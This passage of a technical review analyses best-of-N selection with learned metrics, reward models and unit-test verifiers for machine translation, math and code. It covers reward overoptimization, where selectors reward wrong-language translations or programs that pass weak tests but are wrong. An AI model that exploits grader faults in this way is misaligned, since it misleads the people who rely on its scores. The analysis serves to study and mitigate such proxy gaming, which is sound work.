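BLEU would lead to a different decision, because in the English–Chinese results it puts the 14B model with eight candidates 2.6 points behind the 72B model. Nobody rated translations at N = 8, so the case for this setting depends on neural graders. The comparison also handicaps the 72B model by using a random sample at a temperature of 1.0, when a developer who wanted only one translation would probably use greedy decoding.

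### When word overlap caught the error

For English–Icelandic translation, word overlap was a better guide to quality than the neural metrics. As the pool of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the 72B one, while all the neural metrics rose steadily. Tan and colleagues found that the selected outputs often mixed Icelandic with other languages, such as Chinese.

The paper traces one sentence about the oversight of prisons through increasingly large pools of candidates. The single sample was garbled Icelandic and had a CometKiwi score of 0.30. At 256 candidates, the selected text switched to Chinese partway through and scored 0.41. At 1,024, it was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. CometKiwi reads only the source and the candidate, so it may have rewarded a fluent translation into the wrong language.

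That doesn't explain why the neural graders failed, because they had the Icelandic reference. They seem to have rewarded matching meaning in any language, whereas BLEU gives almost no credit to a Chinese text when the reference is Icelandic. The smaller Qwen models wrote poor Icelandic, so a large pool was likely to contain a candidate in a language they wrote better. A program that identifies languages would catch this error, but subtler errors could still mislead both the selector and the neural graders.

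A large drop in word overlap is therefore worth investigating even if every neural metric improves. Selecting translations into German with BLEURT and into Icelandic with CometKiwi both produced such a drop, and only reading the translations could show which one was harmless.

### The case against grading without references

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue for keeping references. Their argument runs as follows:

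1. A reference-free metric takes a source and an output and returns a score. A translation model can do the same, since it assigns a probability to any translation of a source.
2. The metric is therefore equivalent to a translation model, and the outputs it scores highest are the best translations by its own standard.
3. A developer can search for those outputs when the system is running, because the search needs no reference.
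4. A higher score may then mean only that the system has come to resemble the model inside the metric, faults included.

One of their examples uses Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. The German *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which a man has "only one powerful cat", and a lower score, −1.6, to the correct human translation about a hangover.

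They also used COMET-QE, an older relative of CometKiwi, to select among translations from a strong German–English system. This raised the COMET-QE score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in the 2019 WMT competition. They then treated each metric's highest-scoring translations as references and measured how similar other systems' translations were to them. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src and 0.92 with COMET-QE, so scoring a translation with either metric was much like comparing it with the metric's own highest-scoring output.

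The argument is sound as a warning about graders. WMT's organizers gave a similar warning in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They said their ranking, which was based on automatic metrics, might favor systems that use quality estimation or MBR to select their output, and that a human evaluation would replace it.

But the evidence that heavily optimized outputs were poor is weaker. Deutsch and colleagues considered human ratings too expensive, so they judged quality with reference-based metrics, including ROUGE for summaries. The outputs often scored average or worse, but if ROUGE misses real improvements, a low ROUGE score can't rule them out. Tan and colleagues' study also follows much of Deutsch and colleagues' advice, because it uses a reference-free metric only to select outputs and gives every grader a reference.

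In their fourth step, they point out that a system whose output is better than the translation the metric scores highest will lose points for differing from it. The same happens with a human reference when the machine translation is better. In Kovacs and colleagues' study, raters scored Gemini's greedy translations above the references in all six language pairs they judged.

Those raters' scores also show that word overlap can track quality poorly. On Chinese–English, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.04 for chrF and 0.10 for sentence BLEU, compared with 0.27 for CometKiwi and 0.34 for one version of xCOMET. The gap was smaller in other language pairs. Neural metrics had selected most of the rated translations, so the figures may not hold for an ordinary pool. Still, they suggest that replacing a biased neural grader with BLEU would make grading worse for Chinese–English.

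Relying on one mediocre reference may be a bigger problem than counting words. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. BLEU agreed with people's choices more than 72% of the time with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 74.2% of the time with five references. Two reward models agreed with people between 75% and 78% of the time. With a reference from a tiny model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

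The two answers in each pair came from different chatbots, which made many of the choices easier than choosing among 64 answers from one model. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different. Still, a researcher who wants to keep a word-overlap grader could probably improve it with little effort by adding good references.

References can help trained metrics too. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that standard reference-based metrics beat large language models at scoring individual segments, though the language models did well at ranking whole systems.

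### Why two sets of human ratings disagree

Tan and colleagues found large human-rated gains from selecting with a single learned metric, while Kovacs and colleagues found no general gain. Their studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Qwen2.5 ratings (Tan) | Gemini ratings (Kovacs) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Five open-weight models, 3B to 72B | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Baseline | One sample at temperature 1.0 | Greedy decoding |
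| Pool size | 1,024 | 128 |
| Selector | CometKiwi (2022) | Eight single metrics, including a larger 2023 CometKiwi |
| Languages | English–Japanese | English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili; Chinese–English |
| Segments | 50 per model size | 400 per language pair |
| Raters | Four, who rated every segment | One per segment |
| Scale | Overall score, 0 to 100, with errors marked | Weighted error count, 0 to 25 |

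The choice of baseline could explain the disagreement by itself. Suppose greedy translations are 0.8 standard deviations better than the average sample, and the selector has a within-pool correlation of 0.3 with human ratings. Selecting from 128 candidates then gains 0.78 standard deviations over a random sample, which looks like a clear success but is no better than greedy decoding. Neither study had people rate both baselines, so the real gap between them is unknown. In summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, gave better results than higher temperatures.

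But the choice of baseline can't explain all the human evidence. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, BLEURT selection beat beam search, which is at least as strong a baseline as greedy decoding for that kind of model. However, the generator was much weaker than Gemini. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that earlier gains came mostly from better fluency and style, and that current models are already fluent without selection. That would leave only the selector's tendency to prefer fluent but inaccurate translations.

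In one of their examples, a seller says in Chinese that an item hasn't been sent yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a smooth English version that said the item was out of stock. The greedy translation was clumsier but correct.

The results for Qwen2.5 fit this explanation, since the gain shrank from 23 points for the 7B model to 5 for the 72B model. They also fit the explanation based on the baseline, because random sampling probably damages a small model's Japanese more than a large one's.

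The selectors differed too, but a better selector is unlikely to explain the gains with Qwen2.5. The closest match in the Gemini study was the larger CometKiwi, whose picks people rated only for English–German and Chinese–English. Its picks had a higher average error score than greedy decoding for all four types of English–German text and all three types of Chinese–English text, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Under the correlation formula, increasing the pool from 128 to 1,024 would raise the expected gain by only about a quarter.

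The rating method also doesn't seem enough to turn a large gain into none. An overall score may give more credit for fluency than an error count does, which would favor the Qwen2.5 results. The Gemini study had only one rater per segment, but that person scored every system's translation of it, which makes comparisons between systems fairer. With 400 segments per pair, the study should have detected gains close to those of the small Qwen models.

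In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had people rate translations separately for accuracy, fluency and style in five languages. The newer Qwen3-32B translated each sentence up to 30 times, either independently or by repeatedly revising its earlier attempts, and a version of CometKiwi selected one translation. The translations selected from the revised attempts were rated above the model's first translation on all three qualities, so a learned selector can improve fluency without reducing accuracy. But the first translation was again sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and a single revision without any selector had already improved it.

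When people compared selected translations from the two methods, they found those from independent samples more accurate and those from repeated revision more fluent and better in style. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source sentence loses influence as earlier attempts accumulate in the prompt. A grader that mostly measures accuracy could therefore rank the methods differently from one that mostly measures fluency, even if both measure well.

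One experiment could distinguish the main explanations. Several generators, from a 7B model to a current leading one, would each produce a greedy translation and a random sample of every sentence, and CometKiwi would pick one translation from each of three nested pools of 32, 128 and 1,024 samples. The same raters would score all five translations separately for accuracy and fluency, without knowing their origin. If the picks beat the random sample but not the greedy translation for every generator, the choice of baseline explains the disagreement. If they beat the greedy translation only for weak generators, the quality of the generator matters more. Comparing the ratings at 32 and 1,024 would also show whether human scores fall as BLEU does.

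## Whether quality levels off or falls as samples are added

As the pool of candidates grew, Tan and colleagues' neural scores kept rising, Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring reward model stopped helping their largest generator, and Gao and colleagues' gold reward peaked and then fell. The normal-correlation formula can't produce such a peak. Whether a curve turns down depends on how good the highest-scoring answers are, because selection from a large pool almost always picks one of them.

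### A reward that peaks in the wrong place

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study selection in a model simple enough to solve with formulas. Every answer is a number, and the model works as follows:

1. A fixed rule, called the teacher, gives the correct answer $\mu_T$ to each question.
2. The generator learns the rule from noisy examples. Its answers to a new question follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.
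3. The generator draws $N$ answers. The reward for an answer $y$ is $-(y-\mu_R)^2$, so it peaks at $\mu_R$. With a perfect reward, $\mu_R$ equals $\mu_T$. With a flawed one, the peak lies somewhere else.
4. The program picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is its reward and $T$ is the selection temperature. Near zero, the program always takes the top-scoring answer, which is best-of-N. At a very high temperature, it picks almost at random.
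5. The error is the average squared distance between the returned answer and $\mu_T$.

Suppose that the generator's answers centre on the correct one with a standard deviation of 1, and that the selection temperature is zero. The model then gives these errors, depending on how far the reward's peak is from the correct answer:

| Candidates | Peak correct | Peak off by 0.5 | Peak off by 1 | Peak off by 2 |
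|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

A larger pool contains an answer closer to the reward's peak, so the error approaches the squared distance between the peak and the correct answer. When the peak is off by 0.5, the error falls steadily and levels off at 0.25. When the peak is off by 1, the error is lowest with two candidates, because choosing between them mostly removes answers that are far from both the peak and the correct answer. With more candidates, selection pulls the returned answer towards the misplaced peak, and the whole gain disappears. Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large pools gives a threshold of 0.71 standard deviations for this generator. The error falls to its final value if the offset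 is below this threshold, but dips below that value and rises back to it if the offset is larger.

When the peak is correct, the error falls as $1/N^2$. The chance that a candidate lands within a small distance of the correct answer is proportional to that distance, so the closest of $N$ candidates is typically at a distance proportional to $1/N$, and squaring gives $1/N^2$. The full result for large $N$ is

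$$\text{error}\approx\frac{\pi s^2}{N^2}\,e^{(m-\mu_T)^2/s^2}$$

Because of the exponential, a generator whose answers centre two standard deviations away from the truth needs about 7.4 times as many candidates as an unbiased one to reach the same error. The error also falls more slowly if the generator rarely produces answers near the correct one. For example, if the density of its answers shrinks in proportion to the distance from the truth, reaching zero at the truth itself, the error falls only as $1/N$.

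### Softer selection

For high selection temperatures, Halder and Pehlevan derive an approximation that holds for almost any generator, reward and measure of error. Write $\ell$ for an answer's error and $\bar r$ for the average reward:

$$\text{error}\approx\bar\ell+\Big(1-\tfrac1N\Big)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)}{T}+\Big(1-\tfrac1N\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac2N\Big)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell,(r-\bar r)^2\big)}{2T^2}$$

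The first covariance is negative if answers with higher rewards have smaller errors, so this term is the benefit of selection. The second is positive if answers with unusual rewards, whether high or low, tend to have larger errors, so this term is a harm, and it takes effect later. With 2 candidates, the benefit has reached half of its final size and the harm is zero. With 4 candidates, the benefit has reached 75% of its final size and the harm 38%, and with 16 they have reached 94% and 82%. If the harm is large enough, the error is therefore lowest at some finite $N$. The approximation holds only when selection is so soft that the gains are also small, but it shows how the error can fall and then rise even when the reward is usefully related to quality on average.

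For a given pool size, a flawed reward also has a best selection temperature. If the temperature is too high, the program ignores useful information in the reward. If it is too low, the program selects samples near the reward's peak, which is not where quality peaks. The best temperature is higher when the reward is more flawed.

When selection is soft, a reward that peaks slightly beyond the truth, on the side away from the generator's average, gives a smaller error than the correct reward. This is because soft selection returns answers that are still partly drawn towards that average.

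Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and one of two models scored them. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model trained to check each step, accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, and the error fell almost steadily as the pool grew. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model prompted to give a score from 0 to 10, accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point and peaked at a finite pool size. A more detailed prompt for Mistral lowered the best selection temperature, as the theory predicts for a better reward.

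They call the agreement qualitative, and that seems right. The contrast between 10 points and 1 is clear, but a curve that rises by only 1 point could easily show a peak by chance. A GSM8K answer is also either right or wrong, so a selector can't choose one that is 0.5 away from the truth.

### Whether right or wrong answers supply the extreme scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a paper from NEC, analyses tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. If a share $p$ of the generator's answers to a problem is correct, a large pool of $N$ answers contains about $pN$ correct and $(1-p)N$ incorrect ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones.

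Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and those of incorrect answers one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With four of each in the pool, the top correct score averages 3.0 and the top incorrect score 2.1. With 64 of each, the averages are 4.3 and 4.7. The higher mean matters most in a small pool, but the wider spread matters most in a large one. That gives four possible curves for a single problem:

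| Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and incorrect answers, the turning point of a curve that rises and then falls is at roughly

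$$N^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

In the example, the formula puts the turning point at about 7 candidates. It predicted the best pool size well in the NEC team's simulations with normally distributed scores. But because the formula contains an exponential, small changes in the spreads move the turning point enormously. For GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average means and variances listed in the paper put the turning point at about 22 candidates for a reward model called RAMO and about 124 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. For another reward model scoring Pythia-12B's MATH solutions, the two spreads are so similar that the turning point is far beyond any pool anyone could draw.

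The analysis also includes a scaling law for the cases where accuracy rises towards 100%. With oracle selection, the failure rate is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. With an imperfect selector and normally distributed scores, it shrinks only as a power of $N$, roughly

$$N^{-(\sigma_c^2/\sigma_w^2-1)}$$

apart from factors that change more slowly. If the scores of correct answers are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of incorrect ones, ten times as many candidates cut the failure rate to about an eighteenth. For an oracle with $p=0.2$, going from 10 candidates to 100 cuts failures from 11% to about two in ten billion.

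To test the theory on real scores, the team used six reward models to score Brown and colleagues' stored pools of 10,000 answers, which cover 2,878 combinations of problem and generator in mathematics, formal proof and code. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean but incorrect answers had the wider spread of scores, so the theory predicts that quality will eventually fall as samples are added.

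Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct picks for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained from Qwen3, over all problems and over those where the team found that accuracy fell:

| Candidates | All problems | Problems where accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| 256 | 36.4 | 16.2 |
| 2,048 | 38.7 | 14.2 |
| 8,192 | 39.5 | 4.9 |

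Average quality can therefore rise or level off while quality falls on some problems, because gains on others offset the losses. But these losses appeared late, after many candidates had been added. With up to 256 candidates, average quality did not fall even on the problems in the right-hand column.

The steep drop at the end is less certain than it looks. The simulated pools came from a fixed store of 10,000 answers, so with 8,192 draws the store's top-scoring answer is selected more than half the time, and the result for each problem depends mostly on whether that answer is correct. The normal curve also fits the scores only roughly. On Pythia-12B's MATH solutions, it failed a goodness-of-fit test for more than half of the problems with most of the reward models, and skewed curves fitted better. A poor fit matters most at the extreme scores, and the turning point depends on those scores.

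### Checks that only pass or fail

Some selectors don't rank answers at all. A developer can run unit tests on one candidate after another and return the first that passes. Suppose that the generator is right with probability $p$, that the check accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ (its true-positive rate), and that it accepts an incorrect one with probability $f$ (its false-positive rate). Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

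- The answer is correct and the check accepts it, with probability $pt$.
- The answer is incorrect and the check accepts it, with probability $(1-p)f$.
- The check rejects the answer, and the generator tries again.

Rejected attempts have no effect on what follows, so the accuracy of the first accepted answer is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

With $p=0.1$, $t=1$ and $f=0.05$, this is 0.1/0.145, or about 69%, whether the check accepts the first attempt or the hundredth. More attempts only make it more likely that the check accepts one, which happens 79% of the time with ten attempts and 99% of the time with thirty. The share of prompts that get a correct answer therefore rises from 10% with one attempt to 55% with ten, and levels off at 69%.

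With the same $t$ and $f$ but only one correct answer in 100, the first accepted answer is right just 17% of the time.

The formula describes one problem, or a set of equally hard ones. On a realistic mixture, later acceptances are less reliable, because the easy problems leave the queue early. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give parameters for a simple version of this, based on Llama 3.1 8B and the HumanEval coding benchmark. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These numbers give the following results, as percentages of all problems except in the last column:

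| Attempt | Problems still open | Correct program accepted | Incorrect program accepted | Share of acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

An accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one, regardless of which attempt produced it. Only 10% of the easy problems remain after the first rejection, compared with 65% of the hard ones, so the later rows consist almost entirely of hard problems.

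### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

In this example, accuracy over all problems still rises with more attempts, from 56% with one towards 72% with no limit. But the total score can fall if wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a correct program scores 1, an accepted but incorrect one scores −1, and returning nothing scores 0. The second attempt then adds 8.5 − 6.1 = 2.4 points per 100 problems, while the third loses 1.1, so two attempts are best. If the penalty for an incorrect program is 2, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about 5, the developer does better not using the model at all.

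Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in real programs. They collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem from each model, accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and graded the accepted programs with the much larger HumanEval+ test set. One accepted program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. With a penalty of 4 for each incorrect program, the best limit was at most 5 attempts for all four models they examined from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even with no penalty for computation.

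Weaker models also had a lower ceiling. Their programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many times they tried.

The exact limits on attempts apply to models and tests from 2024, and they varied even among those. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong acceptances grew much more slowly with further attempts, so the best limit was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also used tests written by people, which a developer rarely has for a new task. Tests written by a language model could reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

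### One curve for scores and checks

A developer can turn a selector that gives scores into a pass/fail check by accepting any answer that scores above a threshold. A strict threshold accepts few incorrect answers but also rejects some correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate $t$ against the false-positive rate $f$ for every possible threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a given question, this curve and the generator's accuracy $p$ together determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and taking the first answer above a threshold.

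For best-of-N, the argument counts the ways to fail. The program returns an incorrect answer if that answer outscores the other $N-1$ candidates. Suppose a share $f$ of incorrect answers scores above it. A share $t(f)$ of correct answers then does so too, and a random rival scores lower with probability $(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-t(f))$. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the incorrect winner, and for a random incorrect answer every value of $f$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so

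$$\text{accuracy}=1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\big[(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-t(f))\big]^{N-1}df$$

On right-or-wrong tasks, accuracy can fall as $N$ grows only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. No such range exists if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right.

The limit for very large pools depends only on the left end of the curve, where the threshold is strictest. Let $S$ be the slope there, which is how many times likelier a correct answer is than an incorrect one to get a score at the very top. If no correct answers outscore every incorrect one, accuracy approaches

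$$\frac{Sp}{Sp+(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $S=20$, the limit is 69%. The check with $t=1$ and $f=0.05$ has the same limit because its ratio of $t$ to $f$ is also 20. The NEC team's rising and falling curves are the extreme cases. Accuracy falls to zero if incorrect answers have the wider bell curve, because $S$ is then zero, and approaches 100% if correct answers have it, because $S$ then has no upper limit.

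Results from small pools provide almost no information about $S$. Going from one candidate to two adds $p(1-p)(2A-1)$ to accuracy, where $A$ is the area under the whole ROC curve, and two selectors can have the same area but very different slopes $S$ at the left end. Dorner and colleagues prove that any selector whose accuracy would level off below 100% can be altered so that its accuracy barely changes up to any chosen pool size but eventually goes to 0 or to 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot collapse, but it could still level off soon or approach 100%.

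They saw a mild version of this on GSM8K. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as selectors in small pools but differed noticeably in larger ones. The theory closely predicted accuracy on individual questions. This is stronger evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can forecast new results, because the ROC curves and the simulated results came from the same 1,000 answers.

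Dorner and colleagues also prove that, with a concave ROC curve, taking the first answer above a suitable threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Both methods reach the same accuracy in the limit of many samples. However, the threshold method has to check each answer before generating the next, whereas best-of-N can generate all its candidates at once. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible depends on how well the generator covers good answers, as well as on the ROC curve.

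### Measurements that tell the cases apart

The most direct test is to grade the answers the selector returns at several pool sizes, up to the size the developer plans to use. This takes fewer grades if the pools are nested, so that the first 4 of 64 candidates form the pool of 4 and the first 16 form the pool of 16, because an answer that wins at more than one size is graded only once. The winner changes three times out of four when the pool quadruples, so comparing pools of 1, 4, 16 and 64 takes 3.25 grades per prompt on average. With 400 prompts, if the answers at two pool sizes differ in correctness on a fifth of them, a change in accuracy of less than about 4 percentage points could be noise.

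To find out whether a larger pool would help, the developer needs grades for the highest-scoring answers to the same problem. Suppose 30% of all answers to a problem are correct, but 60% of the top 1% by score are correct and only 40% of the top 0.1%. Best-of-100 will then do well, but best-of-1,000 will do worse. For tasks rated on a scale, the average human rating can replace the share of correct answers.

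The important measure of a pass/fail check is its false-positive rate on problems the generator usually gets wrong. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) grades verifiers in a similar way. Some are artificial, built to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of a calibration set of incorrect programs, while the real ones use the public or private tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. A small calibration set isn't enough when correct answers are rare. A check that accepts none of 100 incorrect answers could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. If only one answer in 100 is correct, the first answer accepted at that rate would be right only a quarter of the time.

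The developer should also record, for each successive attempt, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while that share is above $c/(1+c)$, ignoring the cost of compute. The threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit and 80% when the harm is four times as large.

The NEC team's stopping rule gives a rough warning that accuracy may fall with more samples, without needing graded answers. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two bell curves to the selector's scores for the prompt and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. With the Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 candidates, the rule reduced the number of samples by 28%, and overall accuracy was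 39.4% instead of 39.5%. On the problems where accuracy fell as samples were added, the rule raised final accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% reached with the first 32 candidates.

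## Whether the selector can be improved, and at what cost

Stopping early limits the damage from a poor selector but doesn't improve how it ranks the candidates. To gain more from the same pool, a developer has to make the selector's scores correlate better with true quality within that pool. Views differ on whether this is possible, because a selector trained on the grading metric, such as Ma and colleagues' ranker, may mostly learn that metric's faults.

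### Learning the grader, faults included

Suppose that a grader's score is true quality plus a bias, and that the two are independent and vary equally within a pool. Suppose also that a second grader has a different, unrelated bias of the same size. Three possible selectors would then have these within-pool correlations:

| Selector | With the grader | With true quality | With the second grader |
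|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the grader | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Perfect judge of quality | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Detects only the grader's bias | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Under the correlation formula, a perfect judge and a selector that has learned only the first grader's faults would each recover 71% of the headroom on that grader. A copy of the first grader would score higher than both. A good score on the training metric is therefore weak evidence of real improvement, even on new prompts. The second grader ranks the three selectors correctly.

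*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand et al., 2026) gives an example from image generation. Several networks each picked an image for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", and ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, graded the picks. ImageReward gave the highest grade to its own pick, which contained a banana.

Their averages show the same effect. Without selection, images had an average ImageReward score of 0.33. Selecting with ImageReward raised it to about 1.22, while selecting with either of two other metrics raised it to about 0.6, roughly a third of the gain. Some of the difference may be real quality that only ImageReward detects, but the banana example shows that not all of it is.

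A second grader helps only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's, so BLEU is a poor check on a selector trained on ROUGE-L. An answer key or hidden tests are much better, and human ratings are the best check for open-ended text.

The developer should also fix N and any other settings before grading, because the winner's curse applies to choosing settings too. If ten settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 1 point, the setting with the highest measured accuracy will look about 1.5 points better than it is.

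### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they learned from. *From Curiosity to Caution* therefore subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each reward. The method, called caution, works as follows:

1. The generator answers a set of training questions. Nobody needs to grade the answers.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's hidden state for each answer.
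3. At selection time, the program measures the predictor's squared error on each candidate. The error is usually small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
4. The program subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and returns the candidate with the highest result.

With $T$ for the hidden state, $P$ for the prediction and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the score is

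$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The extra scoring costs about as much as the reward model itself. In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and the reward model was OASST. The predictor learned only from GSM8K questions. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
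|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The grading used an answer key, so the selector couldn't have gained by sharing a grader's bias. The improvement of 9.6 points on GSM8K at N = 512 is good evidence that the penalty works there. The gain over the reward model is smaller, at 3.3 points, when each is measured at its best N, and those values of N were chosen after seeing the results.

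The last column shows that the penalty did better without the reward on two of the three benchmarks, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the penalty repairs the reward model. Used alone, the penalty picks the candidate most like the generator's usual answers, which is roughly what majority voting does. The main comparison leaves out majority voting, so it's unclear whether the extra network beats a simple vote.

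Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was wrong and was not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed below 14% for every method, which is surprisingly low for this generator and suggests that many of those answers may have failed on format too.

Smaller predictors worked better. Larger ones reproduced the hidden states more accurately but led to lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones), apparently because they also reproduced the hidden states of unusual answers well. Raising the penalty's share of the weight from 40% to 80% increased accuracy at N = 512 from 76.0% to 81.0%. A developer would need some graded answers to choose the weight.

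On problems that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts, correct answers are themselves unusual, so a penalty on unusual answers could remove them along with the overrated ones.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N keeps the same scores but changes how the program selects the final candidate. In this method, which Halder and Pehlevan studied, it picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's reward and $\lambda$ is one over the selection temperature. A larger $\lambda$ favors the top candidate more strongly.

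Khalaf and colleagues choose the setting with an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer first grades a set of sampled answers, once, and converts each reward-model score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. The grades then give an estimate of $r_t(u)$, the average true reward at each percentile. Since the best of $N$ has a percentile density of $Nu^{N-1}$, its expected true reward is

$$f(N)=\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

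HedgeTune finds the $N$ at which the slope of $f$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

If the true reward at percentile $u$ is $r_t(u)=u-0.5u^{99}$, it rises until the 96th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the top. The expected true reward is 0.50 for a single sample, peaks at 0.87 with 15 candidates and falls to 0.54 with 1,000, so HedgeTune would return 15. For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune looks for the $\lambda$ at which percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected answers, so that a small increase in $\lambda$ would no longer help.

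Khalaf and colleagues state that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. That holds if $r_t$ has at most one turning point, but not in general. With $r_t(u)=u-u^{30}+u^{1000}$, the expected reward rises to 0.70 at 6 candidates, falls to 0.29 at about 170 and then climbs to 0.91 at 10,000. Solving the equation could return the minimum near 170, so it's safer to compute $f$ over the whole range of $N$.

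In a synthetic test, a model generated 60,000 answers to one prompt, and the proxy reward matched the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, which it ranked in the wrong order. From about 50 candidates onwards, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N with the same number of candidates. A second test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on noisy preference labels from a larger "gold" reward model. In cases where the gold reward under plain best-of-N rose and then fell as candidates were added, soft selection reached the peak and stayed there. When the small model always disagreed with the gold one, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which picks a candidate at random.

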